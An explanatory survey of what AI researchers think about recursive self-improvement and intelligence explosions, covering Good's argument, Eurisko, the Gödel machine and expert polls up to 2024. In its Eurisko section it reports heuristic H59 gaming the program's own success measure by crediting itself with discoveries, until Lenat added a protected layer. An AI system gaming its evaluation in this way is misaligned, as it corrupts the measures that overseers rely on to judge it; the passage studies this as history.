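# What AI Researchers Think of AI That Does AI Research

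## What self-improving AI means and the ways of doubting it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic description of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and some of the companies that train the most capable AI models now openly work toward it. Few of the researchers who have explained their views at length call recursive self-improvement impossible, but many doubt that it would bring the runaway acceleration Good expected. Percentages for the field as a whole are less reliable, because they depend on who answered and how the question was worded.

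Recursive self-improvement is distinct from two related terms. AI research and development (R&D) automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of designing, training and testing new AI systems. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the last, so that progress accelerates sharply.

Common usage is looser than this. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, noted that some people say "recursive self-improvement" whenever a model's abilities help improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that needs no humans at all. The two stopped using it as a technical term. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead applies it to all such feedback, even loops whose gains quickly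 fizzle out.

Definitions of "intelligence explosion" also vary. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and gave them a definition that ends with growth becoming exponential and the process no longer requiring people. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term for a dramatic acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. Someone who thinks AI progress is already exponential and will stay so could expect exponential growth without expecting a dramatic acceleration. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, uses a stricter definition, in which accelerated growth in intelligence must also cause a discontinuity in human history.

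Ord makes the difference exact with an equation from economics. Let A measure an AI system's capability, and suppose it grows at the rate dA/dt = k·A^r, where k is a constant and r sets how strongly present capability affects further improvement. If r = 0, there is no feedback and capability grows by the same amount every year. If r = 1, it grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and capability would become infinite at a finite date, though Ord expects any real process to depart from the curve before then. The range between 0 and 1 matters most for understanding the doubters. In that range the feedback is real, because a better system improves faster, but growth is still slower than exponential.

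### Good's argument, step by step

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the 1965 argument as a series of premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one they reject. The version below arranges the premises slightly differently and shows which doubters reject each one.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Anyone who thinks that machines cannot reach human intelligence stops here. Chalmers cites John Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem that humans outdo any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who held that no computer could emulate human thought. He replies that the argument never requires the machine to be a conventional computer. People who put such a machine centuries away also stop here, for a quite different reason.

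2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities. A doubter may answer that intelligence and skill at design can come apart, so that a cleverer system need not be a better engineer. Or the doubter may say that AI research is more than thinking, because it also takes experiments, and experiments use up computing power, data and time.

3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a better machine than people can. This fails if there is a ceiling on possible intelligence and the machine already sits near it. Chalmers finds a ceiling so close to the human level unlikely, since evolution would have had to stop just short of it by chance.

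4. The better machine designs a better one still, and so on. Good left this repetition implicit. It rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Believers in diminishing returns reject exactly this. If every generation is 10 percent better than the one before, 49 generations give a hundredfold improvement. If the gains go 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and onward by halves, the total never gets much past 21 percent, however many generations follow.

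5. An intelligence explosion results and leaves human intelligence far behind. Here a doubter can grant every ability in the earlier steps and deny that anyone will use it, because of a disaster, a loss of appetite or a ban. Chalmers thought a lack of will, or deliberate prevention, the likeliest thing to stop the process.

Good ends the passage by saying that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out the condition.

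### Three claims that run together

The argument moves very quickly from a machine that outdoes people to an intelligence explosion. Most of the current disagreement is about the steps in between. It helps to separate three claims: that AI can contribute to AI research, that it can replace the researchers, and that the resulting loop would speed itself up.

Seventeen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed described a gradual path like this, from tools that make a researcher faster, to systems that handle pieces of a project while people set the direction, to systems that run whole research cycles alone. The claim that AI contributes to AI research is no longer in serious dispute, now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. The replacement of human researchers is still a forecast. Even complete replacement would not guarantee acceleration. Chan and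 colleagues point out that a fully automated research workforce would still see its progress fade if the difficulty of finding new improvements grew faster than the workforce.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts the first claim but rejects the third. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that models are already improving themselves. He describes engineering as "becoming automated today" and expects basic model research to be automated too. But he thinks the best researchers will keep their jobs for some time, because their work consists of intuition and managing complexity, and he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He argues that a takeoff needs a loop that is closed, produces bigger improvements each time round, and loses no efficiency as it runs. He thinks friction undermines all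 three conditions. For example, a researcher gains a great deal from running three or four AI agents at once, but few people could think up 300 or 400 useful tasks a day for a hundred times as many agents.

Whether Lambert counts as a believer or a skeptic depends on the definition. He believes that recursive self-improvement is under way in Ord's inclusive sense, but denies that it will happen in his own sense, which requires a self-amplifying loop. Public statements from the other side are ambiguous in the same way. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but also describes the systems as mere assistants to human programmers. Both descriptions can be true, because a larval version only has to contribute to improving AI.

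### The attitudes to tell apart

A researcher who dismisses self-improving AI may think that it is impossible in principle, that it is possible but far off, or that it could come soon without being explosive. Others think it will probably come soon. Some think it is feasible but too dangerous to pursue, and some don't consider it a respectable subject. People hold these views for different reasons, and one researcher can hold several of them.

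Outright denial was the rarest form of doubt in the interviews, with only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissing the premise that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the physical reality of computation and makes a claim about what hardware permits, although its title suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, is impossible in principle.

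A person can think self-improving AI is possible but distant and still take it very seriously. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it had a better than even chance of arriving before 2100. He also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion deserved far more attention than it got.

Lambert doubts only the explosion, and many others share that doubt. Sixteen of the 25 interview transcripts contain skepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds, though a person can voice a doubt without rejecting the conclusion.

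Chan and colleagues are the most prominent group that expects AI to automate AI research soon. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They write that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, of AI R&D within a few years. They are noticeably less confident about an intelligence explosion, saying only that one could follow.

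Ord gives three reasons against pursuing self-improving AI, which he thinks may be strong. The loop would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them, a single system with bad aims could corrupt all its successors, and with larger jumps between models, society would lose the chance to learn from the harms of middling ones. He also mentions speed limits, enforced pauses and bans on some approaches. A researcher who declines to work on self-improvement for such reasons thinks it would work, so it would be a mistake to count her refusal as disbelief.

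The remaining attitude is disapproval of discussing the subject, which is hardly a belief about AI. In 2010 Chalmers complained that academics resisted the subject, and he put this down to its speculative flavor. Fifteen years later a PhD student told Field and colleagues that academics who raise it risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a researcher at an AI company said that people in universities feared for their funding. Such disapproval keeps people quiet whatever they privately think, so silence in the published literature is poor evidence of disbelief.

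### Why "impossible" and "too difficult" need different evidence

Proving that something is impossible requires a theorem or a law of nature. Failed attempts are not enough, and one working example refutes the claim. Calling something "too difficult to pursue" is a judgment about the resources needed, the chance of success and what else a researcher could do with the same years. That judgment can hold in 2010 but not in 2026, or for a university group with a few processors but not for a company with a data center. The relevant evidence is a record of past attempts, the resources they used and how far they got.

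The Gödel machine counts against the claim that self-improving AI is impossible, though in 2010 it was also a fair example of a research project too difficult to pursue. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003 as a design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Chalmers cites it as a theoretical example of a self-improving system well below human intelligence, but adds that nobody had built one and that there were large practical obstacles to using it as a path to AI.

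### What each kind of evidence can show

Two distortions affect nearly all the evidence on researchers' opinions. A selection effect arises when the people who answer differ from the group they are supposed to represent. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. They found some by searching for papers that used phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through earlier participants' recommendations, so the sample is unlikely to include people who have never thought about the subject. Selection also affects who works where. Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia and join them, so a difference in opinion between companies and universities need not mean that working at a company changes minds. A framing effect is a change in the answers that comes from the wording of the question rather than from a difference in belief.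 The loose definitions above make framing effects more likely, as does the choice of scale. Chalmers observes that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not.

Of these sources, only surveys can estimate how common a view is, and only for the population sampled and the question asked. Interviews can reveal people's reasons, including when two people who both say "no" mean different things. But 25 conversations cannot show what percentage of a profession holds a view, and Field and colleagues disclaim any finding about consensus. A signed statement proves that the people named were willing to endorse its text. It is good evidence that a view has serious adherents, but almost no evidence about the people who did not sign, because some disagreed and others were never asked.

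Theory and measurement can help show whether the researchers are right. Theory can identify the conditions for different kinds of growth. Ord proves that growth can approach a vertical line only if the time for each trip round the loop shrinks toward zero, but he leaves open whether it will. Measurements are needed to settle such questions, and many are missing. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether they do. The two METR researchers are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they found no overwhelming argument that it would fizzle out.

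## The early record, from 1965 to 2016

The first large surveys of AI researchers date from 2016. For the fifty years after Good's argument, the record consists of a handful of small polls, one expert panel's report, and some designs for self-improving programs. One of these, Eurisko, rewrote its own rules freely and often broke itself. Another, the Gödel machine, could make only changes that it had first proved beneficial, and nobody managed to make such proofs practical.

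### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976 to fix a weakness in AM, his earlier program. AM explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb about what is worth trying next. It could invent new mathematical concepts but not powerful new heuristics for working with them. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown thought this was what finally limited AM. Lenat wanted Eurisko to treat heuristics as another subject to explore, so that it could improve its own rules.

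Lenat explained how this worked in *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program. Each heuristic is a record with named slots for its conditions, actions and estimated worth. Mathematical concepts and spaceship weapons are records of the same kind, so a heuristic that can act on a concept can also act on another heuristic.

In one run, a heuristic labeled H12 had done well many times. Another heuristic was to generalize anything that had often succeeded, so Eurisko made a copy of H12 with "or" in place of "and" in the test for when the rule might be relevant. The copy passed that test much more often than the original but was useful no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these new rules were likely to be wrong or too extreme, so Eurisko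 followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It permanently kept the rule about "and" and "or" and a variant of one other.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a wargame called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules. In 1,300 hours of computing time, Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Most human players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. It won the American national tournament in 1981. The organizers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

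Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the 1981 win and Eurisko with about 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. The winning designs relied on loopholes. Under the rules, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 aboard, which was still enough to run the ship.

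Eurisko's other results varied with how thoroughly people had already searched the field. In three-dimensional chip design, which was then very new, it found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. In elementary mathematics, it ran for about 500 hours and produced 11 new heuristics that Lenat considered valuable, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory.

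Eurisko did worst when it worked on its own code. It sometimes replaced one test for equality with a faster one, which occasionally helped but usually introduced a bug. Lenat also let Eurisko modify its control code, which decides what to work on next, hoping the program would improve it. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", and he blamed an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. Eurisko's wider attempts to rewrite code also led him to describe large programs as so delicately balanced that a random change is likely to cause an error.

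Changes to heuristics succeeded more often once Lenat had broken the rules into small pieces with known purposes. At first, a heuristic's conditions and actions were large blocks of code, and altered versions were nearly always useless. As he introduced more specialized slots, the average block shrank from 60 lines to 3, and many more of the altered versions worked. But the set of slots had to keep growing, by about one new kind for every seven heuristics. This complicates the proportionality thesis behind Good's argument. To keep improving, Eurisko needed both better heuristics and a better language for writing them, and Lenat and his colleagues did much of the work on the language themselves.

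Eurisko also produced a heuristic, H59, that exploited the program's own measure of success. H59 quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth, and at first Lenat could not see why. He found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard he wrote, he eventually added a small protected layer that they could not change. This limited Eurisko's ability to modify itself but made its ratings more reliable.

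Lenat was still optimistic in 1983, but he later moved on to Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts. According to LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in self-improving AI, he did so because he had to enter concepts and starting heuristics by hand for each new subject. Haase, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had once made superintelligent machines seem imminent, but that no automated super-mathematicians had followed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to learn why it succeeded in some places and failed in others. Without such studies, it is hard to know how much of Eurisko's trouble came from the idea of self-improvement and how much came from one implementation on early-1980s computers.

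### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, dealt with the problem of harmful changes by forbidding any change without a proof that it helps. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that the machine should maximize. A typical utility function is

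u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where r is the reward at each time step, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life, and E stands for the expected value.

The searcher tries out programs that generate proofs, and it pairs each proof with a candidate rewrite of the machine's code. It looks for a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the searcher. Leaving the code alone would let the search continue, so the proof must also show that the rewrite gives higher utility than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber therefore describes each rewrite as globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources.

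Schmidhuber also described the design's limits. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would therefore have to ignore some real improvements because it could not prove them. Schmidhuber thought this should not worry anyone, since people could not do much without a proof either. This reply is weak for AI research, because researchers regularly adopt a new method after it does better in experiments, with no proof that it will keep doing so.

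Limited time and memory are a more serious practical obstacle. A real machine can use only the improvements it can prove with the resources it has, and the time needed to search all possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If there were ten choices at each step, a 20-step proof would be one of 10^20 candidates. Schmidhuber's searcher saves time by favoring proofs that short programs can generate, but its efficiency guarantee ignores constant factors, which can be enormous. Choosing the axioms is also difficult, because they must describe the environment well enough for a theorem about future reward to follow. It is hard to see what they would be for a program that learns from photographs or conversation.

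A decade after the first paper, Bas Steunebrink still described building the machine as "ongoing work" in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He recalled that programmers once wrote self-modifying code to save expensive memory but mostly gave it up because it caused so many errors. He hoped automated reasoning had matured enough for a machine to decide on its own modifications. Later self-improving systems tested their changes instead of proving them.

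### Small polls and the AAAI panel

The early polls focused on when machines would match people and included little about what might happen afterward. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collects several of them. In about 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show adult human intelligence. The most common answer, given by 25 percent, was more than 50 years. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half considered it negligible, and most of the others considered it substantial.

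In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the workshop that launched the field. The audience included all the living participants of that workshop, along with graduate students and a few theorists. Of 123 people who voted, 41 percent said machines would never be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". On the same day, 21 percent of 89 voters said people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and 14 percent of 110 said the same about the brain's architecture. These are different questions, and the first was especially demanding because it covered "every other aspect" of intelligence. Still, the range from 14 to 41 percent is a reason not to treat "never" as a fixed attitude toward AI.

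One small poll came closer to the subject of AI research. At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, 21 participants estimated when machines would reach several milestones. They gave even odds that a machine would pass for a human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2040 and that machines would do Nobel-level research by 2045. People who attend such a conference are unusually likely to believe that artificial general intelligence is within reach.

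The most direct early statement about an intelligence explosion came from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, convened the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Dietterich and Oren Etzioni. Nineteen of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

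*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panel was also skeptical of a "coming singularity" and of any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One group of panelists wanted to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explain why scientists were comfortable. Some panelists asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence.

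That request was reasonable because the report defined the idea loosely, as computers beginning to design computers more intelligent than themselves. This definition covers recursive self-improvement at any speed, so the group might have doubted that machines would design better machines at all, or only that progress would accelerate rapidly. The chairs gave no vote count and did not explain the technical reasons for the group's doubt. They said that AI scientists openly found the field's progress somewhat disappointing, which may have made an explosion seem remote. The report is good evidence of what a group of eminent researchers was willing to say together in 2009, but not of individual members' later views. Horvitz himself co-signed a warning on the subject in 2026.

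### Müller and Bostrom's poll

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013, publishing a short version in 2014 and the full paper in 2016. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Later surveys kept the term but broadened the definition to cover every task, so their forecast dates are not directly comparable with those from this poll.

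The median respondent gave HLMI even odds of existing by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Seven people, or 4.1 percent, said that it would never reach even odds. But on an earlier question about promising approaches, 17.8 percent had ticked the option that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Some of them must have read that option loosely or answered inconsistently, so the small percentages for "never" deserve little weight.

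Respondents then had to assume that HLMI already existed and estimate how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years, there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
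| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75 percent depends heavily on who replied. Attendees of the general-intelligence conferences, who made up 42 percent of the sample, were the most confident group. The most-cited authors gave a figure of 50 percent, but only 29 of them replied.

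Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought the subject was confused would not take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". To check for bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then did. The two from the group of most-cited authors expected HLMI sooner than that group's median, while the third, from the philosophy conference, expected it later than the median there. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but acknowledged that three replies were too few for a confident judgment.

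The two-year question is the more relevant one to self-improvement, because such a rapid jump would be hard to explain if human researchers were still doing all the work. Müller and Bostrom took the answers to mean that experts thought a fast takeoff unlikely. That is a fair reading for a takeoff that begins once machines can do most jobs. But AI might automate AI research before it can do most other work, in which case much of the acceleration could come before the two years begin. A respondent could also give a low answer while expecting a self-improvement loop that takes ten years. The 30-year answers are even harder to interpret, since people might take AI from human level to far beyond it in three decades by ordinary research. A respondent who answered 90 percent could have been thinking of self-improving machines or just faster computers.

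### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom's surveys gave the wrong impression of expert opinion. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honors for long and significant contributions to AI. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts about AI, describes the poll. The question used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills, and asked when "we" would achieve it.

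Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41 percent. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose "never". Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. People can take a danger seriously even if it is decades away, as they do with climate change. They also argued that Etzioni's results agreed with Bostrom's,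 since more than half of Bostrom's respondents had thought it would take over 25 years to reach even odds of human-level AI, a lower bar than superintelligence.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell were right that researchers can expect superintelligence to be far off and still be concerned about it, but some of their numbers need care. They reported that more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 people in that group replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15. They also suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as well have said that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. But the Fellows Etzioni surveyed had only picked the likeliest of four answers, which doesn't show that they thought it was inevitable. Etzioni replied with an apology for quoting an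 anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his data and said that time would settle the remaining disagreements.

The exchange was about danger and dates, and the poll had not asked how superintelligence would come about. The 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" could have expected slow progress led by people or a sudden explosion in 2060. The "never" answers are a little more informative. Anyone who expected Good's intelligence explosion would also have expected superintelligence, so the 20 Fellows who chose "never", 25 percent of those who replied, presumably did not expect an explosion. That share is a rough minimum for doubt about an explosion among those who replied, but it doesn't show how many of them thought self-improvement impossible. A Fellow could have answered "never" because she expected a ban, or because she thought machines would learn to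 design better machines but always lag behind the best people in social skills.

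## The large surveys of published AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts ran a series of much larger surveys of people who publish AI research. Unlike Etzioni's poll, these surveys described a feedback loop like Good's. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about even odds of being right. In 2016 and 2022, though, nearly half of those who answered called the argument unlikely, and about three in ten called it likely.

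### Who answered

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led all four waves of the survey, each sent to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Its best-known forecasts are for two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from Müller and Bostrom's poll, is defined here as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both depend on what machines can do, whether or not anyone adopts them. The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, gave each milestone a 50 percent chance.

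| Wave | People invited | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 259 on HLMI, 97 on FAOL | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 counted | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

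The first two waves went to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Grace's team contacted about 4,271 of them for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and paid participants $50 or the equivalent. Where they checked, respondents from the original two conferences held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so the survey covers working researchers, many of them early in their careers, rather than the field's leaders.

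For 2016, the table shows how many people answered about each milestone. Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2016 response rate was somewhat higher than 2023's 15 percent. Another team surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019 but reworded many questions, so most of its results cannot be added to the series.

The latest wave dates from December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Searches did not find the survey's own paper, so the figures here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It reports 19,874 invitations and says Grace's team dropped several hundred replies from people they had invited by mistake. The article does not mention the intelligence-explosion questions, so it is unclear whether the 2024 wave repeated them.

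Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions, so far fewer people answer any one question than take the survey. In 2023, 299 of the 2,778 respondents rated the argument for an intelligence explosion, down from 386 in 2022. With samples of that size, chance alone could move a percentage by five or six points in either direction.

### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

In one question, respondents rated how likely they found the argument itself "to be broadly correct": if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", better AI "will accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI". In less than five years, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". AI Impacts gives the full range of answers for two waves.

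| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

The two "unlikely" answers together drew 49 percent in 2016 and 46 percent in 2022, a difference well within sampling error. For 2023, Grace and colleagues show the shares in a chart and report that a majority again chose "about even" or higher, so fewer than half called the argument unlikely. The clearest change between 2016 and 2022 was that the share choosing one of the two most extreme answers fell from 37 to 27 percent.

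The median answer was "about even chance" in all three waves, but this is only weak evidence that opinion was stable, because the category covers 41 to 60 percent. In 2016, the median would have been "unlikely" if two more respondents in every hundred had given that answer.

For the second question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically increase the "rate of global technological improvement", for example tenfold. The median estimates were 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty years, and neither changed from 2016 to 2023.

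The third question made the same assumption but asked about the chance of "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answer for within two years was 10 percent in every wave. The median for within thirty years was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in 2022 and 2023. The question defines "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so these numbers are not necessarily forecasts of superintelligence. Machines no more capable than people would count if they cost a hundredth as much to employ.

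Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the idea substantial credence. That is a reasonable summary of the two-year answers and the answers to the question about the argument. As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, the thirty-year answers are weaker evidence of views on self-improvement, because thirty years leaves time for ordinary progress.

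The question about the argument is the most useful of the three because it isolates the claim that the loop would speed itself up. The argument's premise is that AI does nearly all the research, so respondents could call the argument correct or wrong regardless of whether they expected machines to replace researchers. The answers therefore don't show how many respondents doubted that AI could take over research.

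At most about 20 percent of respondents in 2022 thought an intelligence explosion was impossible. That is the share who chose the lowest category, the only one that includes a probability of zero, and some of them presumably meant a probability of 10 or 15 percent.

The argument is about technology in general, which includes drugs, batteries and aircraft as well as software. A researcher who expected AI to improve explosively while clinical trials and factories went on at their usual pace would have good reason to answer "unlikely", so the results overstate doubt about a loop confined to AI. But the argument claims only that the loop *could* make progress ten times faster. A respondent could agree with that and still think it probably won't happen, so some who answered "likely" may not have expected an explosion.

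Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and respondents' 50 percent date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The medians on all three questions about an intelligence explosion did not change. Researchers seem to treat the arrival of human-level machines and the acceleration that might follow as separate matters.

In 2023, 60 percent of respondents said progress in their own area had been faster during the second half of their time working in it than during the first, and 17 percent said the opposite. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a similar pattern for 2016 and 2022 in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in 2025. These answers don't show that AI was causing the acceleration, since the field's funding and number of researchers were also growing rapidly.

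### When AI could do AI research

The 2023 survey also included forecasts for 39 tasks, three of which are part of AI research. Grace's team counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could choose to build a system that does it and finish building it in less than a year. About 250 people gave estimates for each task.

The easiest of the three tasks was to download an open-source language model and fine-tune it, or train it further, to score better on a chosen benchmark. Respondents collectively gave this at least a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2028. They gave even odds that within 12 years, by about 2035, a machine could replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the same odds that within 19 years, by about 2042, a machine could carry out a new study and write a paper good enough for such a conference. In each case the machine had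 to work from a short instruction or a published study, with no further human input.

The order of the dates matches the gradual path that most of Field and colleagues' interviewees described. But even the hardest of these tasks gives the machine a research question in one sentence, so it does not test the skill of choosing which questions are worth pursuing, which researchers call research taste. A respondent who thought machines would learn taste last could still have given an early date for the paper.

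Grace's team also asked about automating the whole job of AI researcher, along with the jobs of truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. They published the dates for these jobs only in charts. The charts show truck drivers and retail salespeople among the milestones expected by about the mid-2030s, and AI researchers on a much longer timescale, with surgeons and the solution of famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

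The average forecast for AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, with a margin of error from 9 to 35 years. This average covers respondents who named the year in which they would give even odds, after Grace and colleagues trimmed the most extreme replies. The forecast moved about six years earlier for surgeons and under four for retail salespeople, and hardly changed for truck drivers. Grace and colleagues also report that AI researcher was the only one of the four jobs with an earlier forecast than in 2016.

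Respondents still tended to see technical work as hard to automate. When asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Question order may explain some of this, since they had just been thinking about the automation of AI researchers, and so may the common tendency to see one's own job as harder than other people's. Respondents skipped the question about when AI researchers would be automated more than any other in the survey, though 90 percent of those who saw it answered.

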